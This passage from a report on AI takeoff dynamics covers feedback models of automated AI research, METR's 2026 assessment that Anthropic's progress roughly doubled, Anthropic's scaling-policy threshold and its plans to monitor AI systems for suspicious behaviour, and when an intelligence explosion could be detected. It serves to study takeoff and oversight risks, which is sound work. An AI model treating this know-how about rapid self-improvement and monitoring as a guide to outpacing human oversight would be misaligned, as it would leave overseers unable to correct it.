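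The Cobb-Douglas form assumes that extra labour can always make up for missing chips, though in ever larger amounts. A more general form adds the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. Cobb-Douglas is the special case where σ is 1. The table shows how much research effort rises when labour grows but experiment compute doesn't, with γ at 0.5.

| | 100 times the labour | A million times the labour |
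|---|---|---|
| Easy to replace chips (σ = 2) | 30 times the effort | 250,000 times |
| Cobb-Douglas (σ = 1) | 10 times | 1,000 times |
| Hard to replace chips (σ = 0.5) | just under 2 times | 2 times |

If σ is below 1, adding labour cannot raise research effort above a certain ceiling. Progress could then explode only if ideas got easier to find as software improved. But then progress would also explode with a constant number of human researchers, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. If σ is above 1, the shortage of chips matters much less, and the original condition, r above 1, applies.

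Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, computing power became much cheaper relative to wages. If companies responded by buying far more computing power per employee, that suggests computing power and labour are easy to substitute for each other. This gave a σ of 2.58. But the largest models were also growing, and a useful experiment may have to be nearly as large as they are. When Whitfill and Wu counted near-full-size experiments instead of raw computing power, each experiment had become more expensive relative to wages, and the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that labour can't replace experiments at all.

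The data can't show which version is right. There are only 27 data points, and the staff numbers don't separate researchers from other employees. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company, in every year, used a third as much computing power for research as for training, a ratio they took from a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate from Epoch AI, that about 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute that year went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. A wrong but constant ratio would have little effect on either value of σ, but both could be badly off if the ratio changed over the years.

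Eth and Davidson answer the objection by arguing that better algorithms have made experiments more efficient in the past, so the same chips could run more of them as software improves. That argument works if small experiments are informative. But if every test has to be about as large as the biggest training run, a company with a fixed number of chips can't run more tests as its software improves.

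Better research taste would let AI learn more from the same amount of compute. A researcher who can predict a full-size result from a test a thousandth of the size can run a thousand tests with the compute that one full-size test would use. A fixed advantage like this makes research faster but doesn't change whether it accelerates. To change that, AI would have to keep getting better at drawing conclusions from small tests. The research taste that AI systems now lack therefore affects how fast takeoff is as well as when the threshold is reached.

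Some algorithmic improvements also work only with more computing power. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which better algorithms help only up to a limit set by training compute. If training compute is 100 on some scale, raising the quality of the algorithms from 10 to 100 makes the model ten times as capable, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 does nothing until the company adds chips. Reality is less extreme, but algorithmic progress has been faster for large models than for small ones. This dependence on compute is a serious problem for all the historical estimates of r, because they come from years when training compute was growing four- to fivefold annually. With a fixed number of chips, the same research might bring much smaller gains.

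### The time it takes to train a new model

The feedback equation assumes that better software speeds up research immediately. In practice, the company often has to train a new model first. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the time to complete one feedback loop the *generation time*. If the generation time can't fall below some minimum, only a limited number of generations can occur before any given date. Each brings a finite improvement, so software can't become infinitely good by that date, however large r is.

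Reaching infinity would require the time per AI generation to shrink very quickly. If the first generation takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into four years. If the later generations instead take a half, a third and a quarter as long as the first, and so on, the total time grows without limit. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that a company could make generations arbitrarily short.

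Training time alone doesn't prevent an intelligence explosion, though. Ord shows that progress can be faster than exponential without ever reaching infinity. Li and colleagues calculate that if every improvement takes three months to deploy and r is 1.39, the number of times software has doubled in quality since the start will, in the long run, double about every 6.4 months. Software that had become a thousand times as good as at the start would be a million times as good about half a year later.

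The delay matters more at the beginning. A company that needs three months to train each model gets four generations a year. To make five years of ordinary progress in one year, it would have to make 15 months' progress with every generation.

Eth and Davidson point out that training runs could get shorter as algorithms improve. If training became four times as efficient, a company could produce the same model in a quarter of the time. It could instead train for as long as before and get a better model, but it couldn't get the full benefit of both.

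### Tasks that AI still can't do

Even if AI did 90% of the research tasks, people doing the other 10% might hold everything up. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models this with two separate kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work AI gets done on those tasks with a given amount of computing power.

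The equation treats research effort as a single quantity, which implies that enough mediocre researchers can replace any brilliant one. Tadepalli's counterexample is Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. It's implausible that any number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Radford, and the same may be true of many copies of a mediocre AI.

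The limit on research depends on the share of tasks left to people and on how well extra work on one task can make up for too little on another. The table shows the largest possible increase in research capacity, even with unlimited efficiency, if people concentrate on the tasks that AI can't do. The middle column uses Tadepalli's elasticity of 0.61 between tasks.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Limit if tasks can partly make up for one another | Limit if they can't at all |
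|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 370 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 134,000 times | 100 times |

So in this model, progress can accelerate a great deal even if a few tasks are hard to automate, but the acceleration eventually stops unless the share of tasks left to people keeps shrinking. It continues without full automation if that share falls fast enough and efficiency rises fast enough. Without the efficiency gains, the company would only be spreading the same computing power over more and more tasks.

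Each condition has its own return, which must be above 1, as r must in the simpler equation. Tadepalli estimates the return for capability at 3.45 (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) by combining the growth of METR's time horizons with data on how long tasks take people. The estimate for efficiency is 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52). Both conditions held in 49% of the simulations, and efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations. The outcome depended largely on how fast efficiency improved. Progress exploded in 85% of the simulations in the fifth where efficiency improved fastest, and in none of those in the fifth where it improved slowest.

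The model's 49% chance of an explosion leaves out shortages of computing power for experiments and training, and including them would probably lower it. The capability estimate also relies on METR's tidy tasks. If time horizons keep growing while AI remains poor at choosing what to study, the return to capability is well below 3.45, and the tasks left to people could still be the bottleneck.

Progress could also speed up for a while and then stall. Cunningham and colleagues consider a system whose computing costs come from two processes, only one of which AI can improve. If each process accounts for half the cost at the start, eliminating the one AI can improve would only halve the total. A kernel that already gets half of a chip's maximum performance can become at most twice as fast. Today's agents are best at this kind of optimisation, so a sudden acceleration at an AI company might be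 temporary. It might also be confined to skills useful for AI research, with much slower progress in the rest of the economy.

### Is the loop already strong enough?

Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, which Open Philanthropy published in 2023, covers chips and spending as well as software. In the model, as AI becomes more useful, investors spend more on it and AI takes over more of the research on chips. Davidson defined takeoff as the time between AI that could readily do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks and AI that could do all of them. He gave about a 25% chance that this would take less than a year, a 50% chance of less than three years and an 80% chance of less than ten. These periods start well before AI research is automated, so they aren't forecasts of how long change would take afterwards.

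Davidson had almost no data on how much AI was helping researchers. Cunningham and colleagues have some, and use it to ask whether the loop could already sustain itself without more staff or chips. They measure capability on Epoch AI's index, the ECI, and multiply the strengths of three links:

1. **From research effort to better algorithms.** They set this return at 1, because they assume that both effort and algorithmic efficiency tripled each year.
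2. **From better algorithms to capability.** Doubling efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 ECI points, which corresponds to a strength of 6.5 in their equation.
3. **From capability to research effort.** This is how much more research a company gets done when its AI gains one ECI point, and there is almost no direct evidence for it.

The product must exceed 1, so the third link must exceed 1/6.5, or about 15% more research effort for each point.

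Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Anthropic released the older model in February 2025, there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold uplift, or about 9% per point, so Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration. They also think the fourfold figure is probably too high. Ryan Greenblatt's estimate of 1.6 would give only about 3% per point. The true figure could be lower still, because labour is only one part of research effort.

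But the 9% is an average over more than a year, and the effect of each extra point is probably growing. To average 15% over the same 16 points, uplift would have had to reach nearly 12. Anthropic's staff estimated about that much in METR's November report, though such self-reports are weak evidence and these concern a more capable model. METR also reported that the pace of progress nearly doubled, but faster spending may explain part of that, so it doesn't show that the loop can sustain itself either.

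The conclusion also depends on the first link. If algorithms had improved tenfold a year, the highest estimate in the earlier table, the threshold would fall from 15% to about 7% per point, and Anthropic's reported uplift would exceed it. If they had improved only 2.5-fold, the threshold would rise to 18%. Research effort may also be growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assumed. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Unless algorithmic progress has sped up to match, the return to effort is now lower than estimated from the historical data.

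In a METR note (2026), Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, who co-wrote the paper, call its calibration "very loose". They don't find the evidence for any of the bottlenecks overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Money provides another feedback loop. A better model brings in more revenue or investment, which the company spends on chips and data to build the next model. Cunningham and colleagues show that this loop adds to the software loop, so the two together could sustain an acceleration even if software alone couldn't. The funding loop would be slower, because companies have to wait for factories and power stations to be built. But it would relieve the shortage of compute for experiments, the most serious obstacle to the software loop on its own.

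### How early could anyone detect an explosion?

The feedback equation treats progress as smooth and gives a single date for an explosion, but real discoveries arrive at irregular times. Li and colleagues therefore model progress as separate improvements that arrive at random, at a rate that depends on how good the software already is. The condition for an explosion is still that r is above 1, but their model gives a range of possible dates.

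In their example, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. Each improvement doubles the software's quality, and the first takes 4.5 months on average. The model reaches infinity after 19 months on average, but chance alone gives a 90% range of about 10 to 32 months. The uncertainty shrinks as the date approaches, but only in proportion to the time remaining.

Uncertainty about r has a larger effect. Using an illustrative distribution that matches the interval of 0.73 to 2.09, Li and colleagues find a 74% chance that r is above 1. If it is, the median wait is 17 months, but there is a 15% chance that the wait exceeds five years, because a loop with r only slightly above 1 accelerates very slowly. An explosion could therefore look much like ordinary progress for years.

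Li and colleagues also calculate how many improvements an observer must see to distinguish accelerating progress from steady progress with at most a 5% chance of error either way. The answer depends on how large each improvement is. Their approximate formula, which is less accurate for large improvements, gives these results for the same λ and β:

| Each improvement makes software | Improvements needed | Total gain by then | Expected time left |
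|---|---|---|---|
| 1% better | about 130 | 3.6-fold | 10 months |
| Twice as good | about 8 | 256-fold | 2 months |

If an intelligence explosion happens in a few large steps rather than many small ones, observers get less early data, and most of the explosion is over before the pattern is clear.

The calculation also assumes ideal conditions for the observer, who sees every improvement as it happens, knows the normal rate exactly and watches from the moment the acceleration begins. Outsiders see papers and product releases, often months late, and can't always tell which results are real. When OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an AI model in October 2026, it withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error. An observer who didn't know the normal rate in advance might need to see about 1.6 times as many improvements, although Li and colleagues haven't proved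 this.

Anyone who waits for statistical proof may therefore have too little time left to act. In the example with doublings, a response that takes a year to prepare has a 95% chance of being ready in time only if preparation begins while the expected doubling time is at least 5.6 months. The example starts at 4.5 months, so even a response begun on the first day would have less than a 95% chance.

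A company could slow the loop by giving some of its automated researchers other work, such as safety research. Li and colleagues find that diverting a constant share of them only delays the explosion. To keep progress at a steady exponential rate, the company would have to keep raising the share, to 47% once the software was ten times as good as at the start and to 85% once it was a thousand times as good.

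## What did outside evaluators find inside Anthropic in 2026?

In November 2026, METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably the main reason. METR had spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data, whereas outsiders normally judge an AI company's pace by its products, which can appear months after its staff start using the same models. But Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from the published version, so outsiders can check only part of the reasoning.

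### What METR could examine

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR accepted no payment, but it did accept free use of Anthropic's models, which it needed mostly to analyse data.

Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, and records of training compute, staff numbers and spending on AI agents. METR could also see how much more efficient Anthropic's algorithms had become over the years, and it read internal surveys and documents about research that AI had done on its own. Extracts in Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary show that METR interviewed about 15 employees on a wide range of topics, though not the most sensitive ones. In a few cases Anthropic refused to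 hand over information.

Three unreleased models, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, strongly affect the result. Anthropic finished training them between July and October, according to The Indian Express. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that METR looked at the day most employees could first use a model because that date puts unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones. METR neither asked for nor received access to the models, so it worked from records and interviews.

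METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether any findings depended on it. METR writes that it could share its main conclusions freely but that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Publishing everything would have let other people try to combine the evidence, but it would not have settled the matter, since METR and Anthropic researchers were themselves unsure how to do so.

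### How much faster are the models improving?

The main published measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had recently estimated 1.5 or more in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 and 1.7 in the one for Haiku 5.5. Infobae reports that METR's figure is higher than the Haiku one because it includes newer models that Anthropic hasn't released.

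The confidence interval understates the uncertainty in the estimate. According to Brinsa, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from the choice of models. METR also had to assume a distribution for the difficulty of benchmark tasks, and other assumptions gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well, though most results were still close to 2.

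The estimate drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case part of the later rise was catching up. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which would make the comparison with rivals misleading. The first explanation could make a large difference. For example, if scores rose by 10 points a year before October 2025 and 19 points a year since, the pace is 1.9 times as fast, but if the true earlier rate was 13.6 points, it is only 1.4 times as fast.

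Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was likely improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times. They based this judgement on the redacted evidence as well as the AECI result. Some press accounts describe the baseline less precisely as "a year ago".

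It may be too high because it applies only to well-specified tasks, where somebody can say what a good answer looks like. But METR also thinks the index has sometimes risen more slowly than AI's effect on the world. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, gives mathematics as METR's example. AI's scores on mathematics tests haven't been rising much faster than before, even though AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

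### Was it a lasting change or a single jump?

Toby Ord has made the strongest published criticism of the AECI result. Claude Mythos came from a much bigger training run than earlier models, and a run like that usually brings a one-off gain in ability. Allowing for this gain, Ord estimates that progress is about 1.4 times as fast as before. (METR's figure for all developers is also 1.4, but it comes from a different calculation.)

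Suppose scores used to rise by 10 points a year. Then a large model brings a one-time jump of 5 points, and afterwards scores rise by 14 points a year. Over the first year they rise by 19 points, 1.9 times the old rate, but the lasting pace is only 1.4 times the old rate. A forecaster who expects another 19 points the next year will overestimate the gain by 5 points.

Others had raised similar doubts before METR published its assessment. In *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, Forecasting AI Futures suggested that the Mythos jump might be temporary if the model had used more compute than the trend for Anthropic's models implied, but it could not find reliable compute estimates. It also said that Anthropic might have optimised its models for its own internal benchmarks.

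The unreleased models are the best evidence against a single jump, because Anthropic finished training them after Mythos. Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could support the view that progress jumped at Mythos and otherwise continued at the old rate, but he thinks the newer internal models rule that out. METR also considers a lasting change in the rate of progress more plausible because of them. However, there are only three models, all finished within a few months of each other, and outsiders can't test them.

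In a different reply to Ord, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris pointed out that the test scores weren't METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part of the analysis that Anthropic had left unredacted. This is a fair defence of METR's judgement, but outsiders can't weigh the redacted evidence. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tried to check the result with public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but according to Rodriguez he came away convinced. Public data can't replace the redacted evidence, but his check makes it less likely that the acceleration is only a quirk of Anthropic's internal index.

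### Was AI the cause?

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic was already using more computing power each year before October 2025, so compute could explain a faster pace only if its growth had sped up enough. METR's finding partly answers the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who attributed much of Anthropic's speed-up to faster growth in spending and other inputs. But other things that money buys, such as staff or data, could still have contributed. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

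METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, it would be about 1.2 times the old rate without AI. METR calls the guess substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff disagree on the share. The public version omits most of the reasoning behind the 80%.

The interviews are the main evidence that remains. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more. Rodriguez adds that progress sped up around October 2025, when Claude became good enough to write code by itself for hours. The timing alone proves little, because METR thinks causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025. METR's case for AI's role is stronger for October 2026, because a burst of hiring or a single breakthrough could have started the acceleration but would not easily explain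 why it had lasted a year.

The 12-fold gain in productivity that staff reported came from informal Slack polls in which people voted with emoji. A few months earlier, they had reported about half that gain for Claude Mythos 5. METR gave the polls little weight, partly because people answered without much thought.

Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mostly as an assistant. According to a summary by Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, there were early signs of AI working more independently in several parts of model training, but METR concluded that it could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. So if METR is right, the pace of progress doubled while people were still running the research.

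METR also looked for bottlenecks that might soon stop the acceleration, and saw no evidence of significant ones over the next 12 months in algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data. It isn't confident in this finding, because its picture of the bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail. Anthropic also redacted the analysis. For both reasons, the finding adds only a little to the debate about whether a shortage of chips for experiments would stall a software loop. A bottleneck could also still appear after further automation.

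### From a doubled pace to a tenfold labour uplift

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the overall pace, it must be speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra, who made the 2020 compute-based forecast, now works at METR, but she took no part in the assessment and didn't see the redacted evidence. Her argument has three steps.

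The first step separates software from hardware. Training compute and better algorithms both raise effective compute, and their growth rates add up. If training compute keeps growing as before, better algorithms have to supply all of the extra growth:

software speed-up = 1 + (p − 1) / w

Here p is the new overall pace divided by the old one, and w is the share of growth that used to come from software. If p is 2, software progress must be 3 times as fast when w is a half and 2.5 times as fast when w is two-thirds, which matches Cotra's range of 2.5 to 3. She widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

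The second step estimates how much AI must multiply labour to produce a given speedup in software progress. Cotra uses the Cobb-Douglas form and weights experiment compute and labour about equally, so research effort grows only with the square root of labour. AI therefore has to multiply labour by 4 to 9 to make software progress 2 to 3 times as fast.

In the third step, Cotra accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, while the human workforce grows at about its old rate, so AI has to help more and more to maintain the new pace. Cotra estimates the uplift after several months of this at about 10, though she calls the estimate very uncertain.

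She gives no detailed calculation for the last step, but a rough one gives a similar result. Suppose the faster pace has made software twice as good as it would otherwise have been. With a β of 0.5, each doubling requires 41% more research effort. Effort grows with the square root of labour, so labour has to double again. The range of 4 to 9 becomes 8 to 18.

Cotra defines a tenfold uplift as researchers getting as much done in one day as they otherwise would in ten. This would achieve far more than hiring ten times as many staff, because they would get in each other's way. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* used the same kind of definition in the spring, with people doing everything faster, including thinking and meetings. It described even a fourfold gain as very unlikely at the time.

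The result depends most on the pace itself and the weight of labour in research, which Cotra sets at 0.5. The table shows the uplift needed before the third step, assuming that software supplied 60% of the earlier growth and that AI caused the whole acceleration.

| Overall pace compared with before | Labour weight 0.7 | Labour weight 0.5 | Labour weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.8 | 2.3 | 3.9 |
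| 1.4 times | 2.1 | 2.8 | 5.5 |
| 2 times | 4.1 | 7.1 | 26 |
| 3 times | 8.1 | 19 | 133 |

If Ord is right about the pace, an uplift of about 3 would be enough with Cotra's weight. METR's range of unsurprising values runs from about 2 to 19 in the same column, so moderate uncertainty about the pace leads to very large uncertainty about labour.

The Cobb-Douglas form is also an assumption. If labour is a poor substitute for chips, even unlimited labour might only double research effort, and no labour uplift could make software progress 2.5 times as fast. If AI really did double the pace, that would suggest either that the limit is not so tight or that AI helps in some other way. For example, AI could write faster kernels that let the same chips run more experiments, or help people choose better experiments. Such gains would reduce the uplift needed from labour alone.

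Another assumption in the argument is that when index scores rise twice as fast, effective compute is growing twice as fast. A new training method might raise benchmark scores without making AI research proportionally harder, in which case the calculation overestimates the labour needed.

Cotra notes that her answer is surprisingly close to the 12-fold gain that Anthropic's staff reported. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, since the staff figure comes from those Slack polls and her own estimate could easily have been 3 or 20. Her answer is also hard to reconcile with Ryan Greenblatt's estimate of 1.6 for Mythos earlier in the year. To rise from 1.6 to 10, the uplift minus one would have to double almost four times within months. Greenblatt has since said that he was seriously wrong about this year's speed-up, though he meant the pace of progress, not labour uplift in particular.

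### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold for automated research, which the company can meet in two ways. One is to have a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. That is close to full automation. The other is a dramatic acceleration of progress, for which Cotra lists two conditions:

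1. Anthropic observes or expects overall progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research.
2. AI's automation of research is a plausible cause, rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that AI must account for a substantial part of the doubling, but not necessarily all of it, and that the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues. The policy also distinguishes a doubling of progress from a doubling of researchers' productivity, which would be much easier to achieve.

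METR's estimate doesn't show whether Anthropic has met the first condition, because the baselines differ. METR compares the present with March 2024 to October 2025, and it admits that Anthropic's growth in those years may have been unusually slow. Anthropic has to compare the present with the fastest sustained rate from before AI helped much, so a rate twice METR's baseline could be less than twice Anthropic's. Cotra nonetheless concluded from METR's assessment that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

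Anthropic's own position changed within three months:

| Date in 2026 | Where Anthropic stated it | Position |
|---|---|---|
| August | Public risk report | AI has sped up progress, but by less than a factor of 2 |
| September | System card for Claude Opus 5.5 | Speed-up of at least 1.5 |
| 2 November | Amended share-offering filing | "May imminently meet" the threshold |
| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met it, though the assessment is uncertain |
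| 10 November | Second amended filing | The company has met it, judging by what it expects from future models |

The August statement was less certain than it sounded. Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic had lowered its confidence because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. METR also read the private version of the risk report and calculated that one of its leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, but wrote privately that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

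On the same day as its main assessment, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that its models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have crossed the threshold already. Most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not.

McCandlish replied on X that many of the conclusions in METR's assessment matched his own and that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, though it was hard to say exactly how much. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster, worsening the risks METR was worried about. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces the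 post.

The announcement of 10 November is consistent with the Mythos 5.2 system card of 9 November. The card covers a single model, while Anthropic based its decision about the company on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The policy allows this, since Anthropic only has to "observe or expect" the doubling. The rule makes sense because benchmark scores arrive after the research that produced them, and Anthropic acknowledged in its filing of 2 November that it had previously noticed a significant acceleration only after it happened.

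But an expectation is harder for anyone else to check. Zinner notes that Anthropic didn't say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when. METR saw forecasts for future models, but Anthropic redacted those as well. The decision is still informative, because a company about to sell shares has legal reasons to be careful in its filings, but it isn't independent confirmation that progress had already doubled.

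Under its policy, Anthropic plans by this point to be recording all critical activity in AI development and using AI to search those records for security threats, including suspicious behaviour by employees and AI systems. It also plans security research and systematic tests of whether its models are safe. The policy contains stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone. In the filing of 10 November the company wrote only that it was evaluating the implications of having met the threshold.

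Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced on 30 November that the company would also delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment work. Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research aimed at making later models more capable, but safety work would be exempt. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule or can verify the delay, and that Anthropic decides for itself which research counts as safety work.

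McCandlish had also promised a report "in the coming weeks" with Anthropic's own analysis of its pace and where it stood against its policy. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published it by early December.

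## Can capability jump suddenly?

METR's finding at Anthropic was about pace, which can double without a sudden jump. A jump is progress well above trend in a short time. One way to measure it is by how long the old trend would have taken to produce the same gain. If an index normally rises by 12 points a year and a new model scores 6 points above trend, the jump equals six months of normal progress.

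Four things could cause a sudden jump in capability. Researchers might find a new method. AI might take over the last research tasks that still need people. The feedback from better AI to faster research might become strong enough to sustain itself. Or a company might release a model that its staff had already used for a long time, in which case only outsiders would see a jump.

### A new method

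Reasoning models are the clearest recent case of a sudden jump. Epoch AI's April report found that, on three of its four metrics, they brought both a one-off gain and a trend two to three times as steep. Epoch AI later fitted one line to the record-setting models without reasoning and another to those with it, which makes it possible to separate the two effects. In September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, the second line started 4.7 points above the first on the ECI. The first line rose by 6 points a year, so the jump equalled about nine months of progress at that rate. By the end of February 2025 the gap had grown to more than 8 points, because the second line rises by 14 points a year.

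The steeper slope soon mattered more than the jump. The jump was also hard to recognise from one model. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6, which was still within the old trend's range of up to about 137.7 at that date.

A new method may help with only some kinds of work. Epoch AI's fourth metric showed no acceleration. It is based on a test in which models get five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools. The other three metrics concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers.

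### The last tasks that need people

Suppose AI does a share s of the research work, measured by the time people used to spend on it, and needs almost no time to do it. People still do the rest, so research labour speeds up by at most

1 / (1 − s)

This is also the limit in Tadepalli's model if extra work on one task can't make up for too little on another. The second column of the table shows that the last few percentage points matter far more than the earlier ones. The third column assumes that AI needs a twentieth of the human time instead of none. The fourth uses the second column's figures to give the effect on research progress if the company has no extra chips, and if labour and experiment compute count equally in the Cobb-Douglas form.

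| Share of work AI does | Largest labour speed-up | If AI takes a twentieth of the human time | Speed-up in progress with the same chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 1.9 times | 1.4 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 7 times | 3.2 times |
| 95% | 20 times | 10 times | 4.5 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 17 times | 10 times |

A smooth rise in automation can therefore produce an abrupt rise in speed. If the share of tasks automated starts at 50% and grows by two percentage points a month, the labour speed-up takes 20 months to go from 2 to 10, then only four months to go from 10 to 50, even though the rate of automation hasn't changed. With the same chips, the pace of progress rises much less in those four months, from about 3 times the original pace to 7 times. The pace rises even less if experiments are harder to replace than the Cobb-Douglas form assumes.

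Assuming that the human share falls by two points a month makes a jump more likely. The last tasks are probably the hardest, so the human share might instead halve at regular intervals, from 10% to 5% and then to 2.5%. The speed-up would then double at the same intervals, which is fast but not abrupt. Kwa's model works this way near the top of its S-shaped curve, where each doubling of effective compute cuts the remaining human share by about the same factor.

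People also move to tasks that AI can't yet do. Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report*, which explains his Full Takeoff Model, gives the example of office workers who spend more time writing code once AI handles their email. AI then has to produce more code to replace them. By the time only a few tasks are left, most of the staff may be working on them, so automating those tasks takes more computing power but frees a lot of labour at once.

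### Feedback and hidden models

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the risks of advanced AI since the early 2000s, compares self-improving AI to a nuclear reactor. If each neutron sets off 0.99 more on average, a chain that starts with one neutron produces about 100 in all and dies out. If each sets off 1.01 more, there are about 21,000 times as many neutrons after a thousand generations. A tiny change in the material can turn the first outcome into the second. The corresponding threshold in the software loop is r = 1.

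A feedback loop with a multiplier above 1 can still grow slowly. If each generation of neutrons is 1.01 times as large as the last, their number takes 70 generations to double. At three months each, 70 AI generations would take more than 17 years. A sudden jump from feedback therefore needs either a multiplier well above 1 or very short generations.

Capability can appear to jump when a company withholds its models, even if the pace of research hasn't changed. Suppose a company's best model improves by 14 points a year and the company releases a new one every two months, so the public sees steps of a little over 2 points. If the company then releases nothing for eight months, its next release will be more than 9 points above the last, although its own staff saw steady progress. Hidden models already matter in practice, since METR's assessment depended on three that nobody outside Anthropic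 could use.

The public could also see sudden change even if progress inside AI companies is smooth. In Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, Ajeya Cotra describes a fast takeoff in which AI improves rapidly for months while batteries, materials and spacecraft improve little faster than before. Very advanced AI then produces centuries' worth of physical technology within months or less. In her slow version, AI has to automate factories and chip production before the feedback loop becomes strong, so people see physical changes earlier. The world still becomes unrecognisable within a few years.

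### Yudkowsky and Christiano

Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano have argued for years about whether takeoff would be sudden, most extensively in a written exchange in late 2021. Christiano expects rapid change but thinks it will build up visibly. He argues that somebody will have an AI that is good at improving AI before anyone has one that is superb at it, and that companies will use the earlier one because it is profitable. He also thinks that with so many companies looking for improvements, none is likely to find an enormous gain that everyone else has missed.

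By his test, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* turns this test into a ratio between successive doubling times. If output doubles in eight years and then in two, the ratio is 4. Davidson calls ratios of 4 or more fast and ratios of 2 or less slow. His best guess was that a couple of ratios would be 3 or 4, but he saw a more than 20% chance of one above 8.

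Acceleration that sharp has been rare in history. In the figures Davidson uses, the five doublings since 1913 all had ratios below 2, and the four between 1100 and 1913 had ratios between 2 and 3. He reports that AI Impacts found a plausible ratio above 4 around the agricultural revolution.

Yudkowsky's main counterexample is human evolution. Human brains are broadly similar to chimpanzee brains, but only people built cities and rockets. A modest improvement in the brain's design apparently led to an enormous change in what humans could do. Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting for the ability to develop technology, so large gains were still available when that ability appeared. AI companies invest in useful abilities at every stage, so they should find such gains earlier.

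Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagree about how gradually AI would change the economy. Yudkowsky expects regulation and slow institutions to keep AI out of much of the economy until it is overwhelmingly powerful, so output might never go through the slow doubling that Christiano predicts. Davidson allows for this by separating the takeoff of capabilities from the takeoff of their effects. The economy could therefore change suddenly even if capabilities grow as smoothly as Christiano expects.

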